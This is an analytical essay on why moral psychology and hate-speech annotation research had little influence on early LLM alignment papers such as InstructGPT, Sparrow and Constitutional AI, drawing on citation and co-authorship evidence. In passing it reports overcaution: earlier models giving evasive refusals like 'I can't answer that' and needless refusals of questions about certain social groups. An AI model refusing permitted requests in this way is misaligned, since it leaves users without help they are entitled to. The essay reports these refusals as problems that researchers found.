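Only four of the 92 papers were mainly about aligning models with moral values, while 24 predicted the values expressed in a text. Four is probably an undercount, because the search would have missed alignment papers that used terms like "harmlessness" or "human feedback" instead of morality. If alignment researchers did use different words for similar problems, a search for one literature would often have missed the other.

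### Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on AI safety (such as keeping advanced systems under control) or AI ethics (such as bias and privacy). They classified each author by the keywords in that author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

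Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that connect two authors in the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the fields counts against each field's share, but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

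(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 0.83

If the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50%. But the method produces some of the matching, because two people who write a safety paper together both get safety keywords from it and so are more likely to be put in the same category. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and shared papers.

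To find the people who connect the two fields, they also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. According to their abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of these connections, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of the chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the two fields and comes from a few prolific authors who connect the whole network.

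Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is a better sign of a gap. However, the share was slightly lower, at 15.0%, for pairs of ethics researchers.

This study is only indirect evidence about the history of moral psychology and alignment, because it compares safety with ethics rather than psychology with machine learning. Its ethics keywords include "hate speech" and its safety keywords include "human feedback", so it does describe a divide between two of the relevant literatures. But it covers no psychology journals, and it leaves out preprints, which is how Anthropic released its early alignment papers.

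### What five alignment papers cited

Reference lists are a more direct check. The table covers five influential papers from 2021 and 2022, when developers still described their methods in detail. Three are from Anthropic, one is from OpenAI and one is from DeepMind. The DeepMind paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's preferences and on their judgments of whether it had broken specific rules.

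An entry counts if its title, or the sentence that cites it, shows that its main subject is one of the following:

- Moral psychology: empirical research on how people make moral judgments.
- Abusive language: datasets, categories, classifiers or filters for hateful, abusive or toxic text, and work on stopping chatbots from producing it.
- Ethics corpora: collections of moral judgments, and programs built to predict them.

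The figures exclude general work on bias, stereotypes or the risks of language models. The Sparrow figures are minimums because they cover its alphabetical reference list only as far as "Thoppilan".

| Project | References (approximate) | Moral psychology | Abusive language | Ethics corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general assistant (2021) | 50 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 90 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
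| Helpful and Harmless data (2022) | 60 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sparrow (2022) | 90 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 315 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

Two entries were borderline. The InstructGPT list includes a paper on training agents with a "normative prior", and the Constitutional AI list includes one on whether models understand ethical advice. Counting them would raise each list's total for ethics corpora from zero to one, but the totals for moral psychology would still be zero.

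The five entries for ethics corpora refer to two works, ETHICS (three times) and Delphi (twice). Of the 15 entries on abusive language, 13 are about chatbots, language models or tools for detecting toxicity. The other two, both cited by Glaese and colleagues, are a taxonomy of harmful online content and a study of microaggressions on social media. In these entries, the developers cite none of the experiments by Sap, Röttger and their colleagues on how annotators' beliefs or instructions affect their labels.

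Glaese and colleagues did cite psychology research on a different subject, why people keep beliefs despite contrary evidence. They also cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons and Klaus Krippendorff's work on measuring agreement. The last two citations support the view that alignment researchers took such methods from general statistics, which moral psychologists also use.

The companies paid more attention to moral philosophy than to moral psychology. Anthropic's 2021 paper and the InstructGPT paper cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel on what it means to align AI with human values, and Gabriel co-wrote the Sparrow paper. Vida and colleagues found the opposite in their survey of language processing papers, where psychology was more common than philosophy. The difference makes sense if developers were asking whose values a model should follow, while most of the surveyed papers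 were trying to measure values in text.

Citation counts can miss indirect influence. Delphi's training data came largely from Social Chemistry, whose annotators had labelled moral foundations, so a developer who read about Delphi would have encountered some moral psychology. Citation counts can also miss advice from people who aren't cited. The InstructGPT team thanked Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger for discussions and feedback but cited none of their work on hate speech.

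### Annotation problems that developers found themselves

Developers still ran into problems that hate speech researchers had studied. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes three of them without citing any of the earlier annotation studies.

The first problem was the wording of the instructions. Anthropic's earlier models often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", because workers asked only about harm had favored such replies. For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers to choose the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. The models trained for harmlessness then had a much smaller lead over those trained only to be helpful. The team had also switched to workers from a different company, so the new instruction may not explain the whole change. But Röttger and colleagues had shown experimentally that instructions strongly affect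 labels, and a developer who knew this might have tested several wordings before collecting the data.

Differences in how strictly workers rated were another difficulty. Workers who had tried to make a model misbehave rated their own success from 0 to 4. Bai and colleagues warned that these scores might not be well calibrated, since "different workers may have their own personal biases" about the scale. Kennedy and colleagues had published a way to estimate such differences two years earlier, but it requires workers to rate some of the same items, so Anthropic would have had to plan for it from the start.

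The third was how to record an uncertain judgment. When a language model compared two answers, the team could record its choice as 0 or 1 (a hard label) or keep the probability it gave each answer (a soft label). If the model gave answer A a probability of 0.6, a hard label would record a win for A, just as it would for a probability of 0.99. Soft labels worked much better. But when the model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave its chosen answer a probability close to 1, and the team got the best results by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

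Wulczyn and colleagues found in 2016 that classifiers perform better when trained on the share of annotators who label a comment an attack than on the majority vote. Bai and colleagues' result at Anthropic is similar, although their labels came from a model instead of several people. They seem to have reached it independently, and they explained it by citing research on how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy.

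### Researchers who worked in both fields

Author lists show more contact than reference lists do. They show what people worked on, though not necessarily who employed them.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Maarten Sap | Dialect bias and annotators' beliefs in hate speech labels | Delphi, PluriHarms |
| Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen | HateCheck, and types of annotation instructions | XSTest, PRISM |
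| Zeerak Talat | Labelled tweets for hate speech research, published under the name Waseem | A critique of Delphi |
| Amelia Glaese | Side effects of filtering toxic text | Sparrow |
| Sydney Levine | Cognitive models of moral judgment | Delphi, PluriHarms |
| Morteza Dehghani | Moral foundations in tweets and Reddit comments | Moral foundations inside language models |

Glaese's case is the clearest example of people bringing earlier experience to the training of a chatbot. Six of the ten people who wrote DeepMind's 2021 study of detoxification also worked on Sparrow, and the Sparrow team thanked the study's lead author, Johannes Welbl, for discussions about toxicity and rules. The 2021 study had found that an automatic toxicity score often flagged harmless text. For Sparrow, the team asked people whether an answer broke a specific rule. This may have been a response to that finding, but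 the team could have had other reasons to prefer specific rules.

Most of the others went on to test or criticise models, or to build research datasets, rather than train commercial chatbots. They came mainly from hate speech research. The exceptions, Dehghani and Levine, continued to study moral judgment after they turned to language models. The table includes only people found in both fields, so it can't show how many researchers never moved from one to the other.

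### Separate venues

Little moral psychology reached alignment, possibly in part because the two fields published in different places. Engineers who read machine learning papers may never read a psychology journal.

But moral psychologists had been publishing in computer science for years. Dehghani presented a computer model of moral decision-making at a major AI conference in 2008 and a method for detecting moral sentiment in text at an AI workshop in 2016. Of the language-processing papers that Vida and colleagues found, 59 mentioned moral psychology. An alignment researcher could have learned about moral foundations theory by reading only computer science papers.

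Separate venues explain even less in the case of hate speech research, because much of it appeared at language processing conferences. The Sparrow team cited two papers on abusive language from one such conference in 2019, and the InstructGPT team cited the study in which Xu and colleagues attributed some of the harm from detoxification to biased labels. These developers were reading papers closely related to the annotation experiments, and some of them may have known about the experiments but not thought them relevant.

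### Different goals

Psychologists who ask people whether an action is wrong are studying those people, so disagreement is a finding. Developers ask which answer is better in order to improve a model, and disagreement usually makes it harder to decide what the model should do.

Talat and colleagues similarly observed that psychologists and sociologists would normally survey different populations and describe their judgments, whereas Delphi's developers tried to extract general principles from individual answers. They also noted that the work on Delphi was partly annotation and partly research on human participants, which may require approval from an ethics board. A university's ethics board treats people whose opinions are being studied as participants, but a developer may treat people who answer the same questions as contractors, and so have less reason to ask about their backgrounds or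 beliefs.

The requests people sent to InstructGPT support this explanation. Labellers marked only 1.1% of the prompts used to train its reward model as asking for a moral judgment. Customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming, so its developers had little reason to study moral psychology.

The explanation is weaker for Anthropic's work on harmlessness, because a model can't avoid harmful answers without some standard of harm. For "Constitutional AI", Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for comparing answers. One was to choose the answer that sounded most like a "peaceful, ethical, and wise person" such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. They said they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. Their goal was partly moral, but they wanted to test whether a model could apply written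 principles, and rough ones were enough for that.

Developers who want principles that many people accept need to know how people interpret words such as "ethical" and "harmful", and psychology could have helped them find out. Someone who cares strongly about purity and someone who thinks only about suffering could both endorse "choose the less harmful answer" and still expect different choices. Surveys can reveal that difference, but they can't settle which interpretation a model should follow.

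### Cost and speed

One reason Anthropic gave for developing Constitutional AI was speed. Preference training usually requires at least tens of thousands of human labels, and developers may have to collect new ones when they change what they want from the model. With written principles, they can edit a sentence and have a model produce the new labels.

Cost also helps explain why OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, but it doesn't explain why companies left out cheaper practices. Anthropic's regular workers, about 30 people, could each have answered a 20-item moral questionnaire like the one in PluriHarms in a few minutes, at little expense compared with collecting 160,000 comparisons. Linking their answers to their choices would have raised privacy concerns, which might better explain why it wasn't done. But a company that mainly wanted a better assistant might never have thought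 to ask workers about their moral views.

Different goals therefore seem to explain the most. They account for why the teams took no interest in annotators' beliefs, which would have been cheap to measure, and why they were willing to give up repeated labels to save money. This is an inference from what the teams did and cited, since none of them explained why they left moral psychology out.

### Proposals for working together

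In 2019 the alignment researchers Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell published an essay titled *AI safety needs social scientists*. Irving later helped supervise Sparrow, and Askell led Anthropic's 2021 paper and worked on Constitutional AI. A general lack of interest in social science is therefore probably not why moral psychology is missing from those reference lists.

Glaese and colleagues named two questions for cognitive scientists: what kinds of evidence are least affected by people's tendency to defend what they already believe, and how specific a chatbot's rules should be. Specific rules seem easier for raters to apply, but they can't keep hundreds in mind, so the team showed them at most five at a time. Researchers could give different groups of raters broader or narrower rules for the same conversations, then compare the groups' accuracy and speed. Röttger and colleagues' comparison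 of annotation instructions would be a good starting point.

Proposals from the other direction mostly offer developers better ways to measure values, such as the moral questionnaires in PluriHarms and Dehghani's work on finding moral concepts inside models. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving annotators some items twice, which would be the easiest proposal to adopt because a company could add a few repeated comparisons to work it already pays for.

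Vida and colleagues want researchers to define their moral terms, name the theory behind them and build ethical theories into their systems. Defining terms and naming theories would make it easier to see whether a paper measures people's views or endorses them. Building in ethical theories is harder because consequentialists and deontologists disagree about what is right, so a developer would have to choose between their theories or find a way to combine them.

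Roytburg and Miller suggest conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. They also propose shared benchmarks, for example one that tests whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats social groups fairly. Such a test could catch the needless refusals that Chehbouni and colleagues found for questions about some social groups. Their models' training would have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that covered only unsafe requests.
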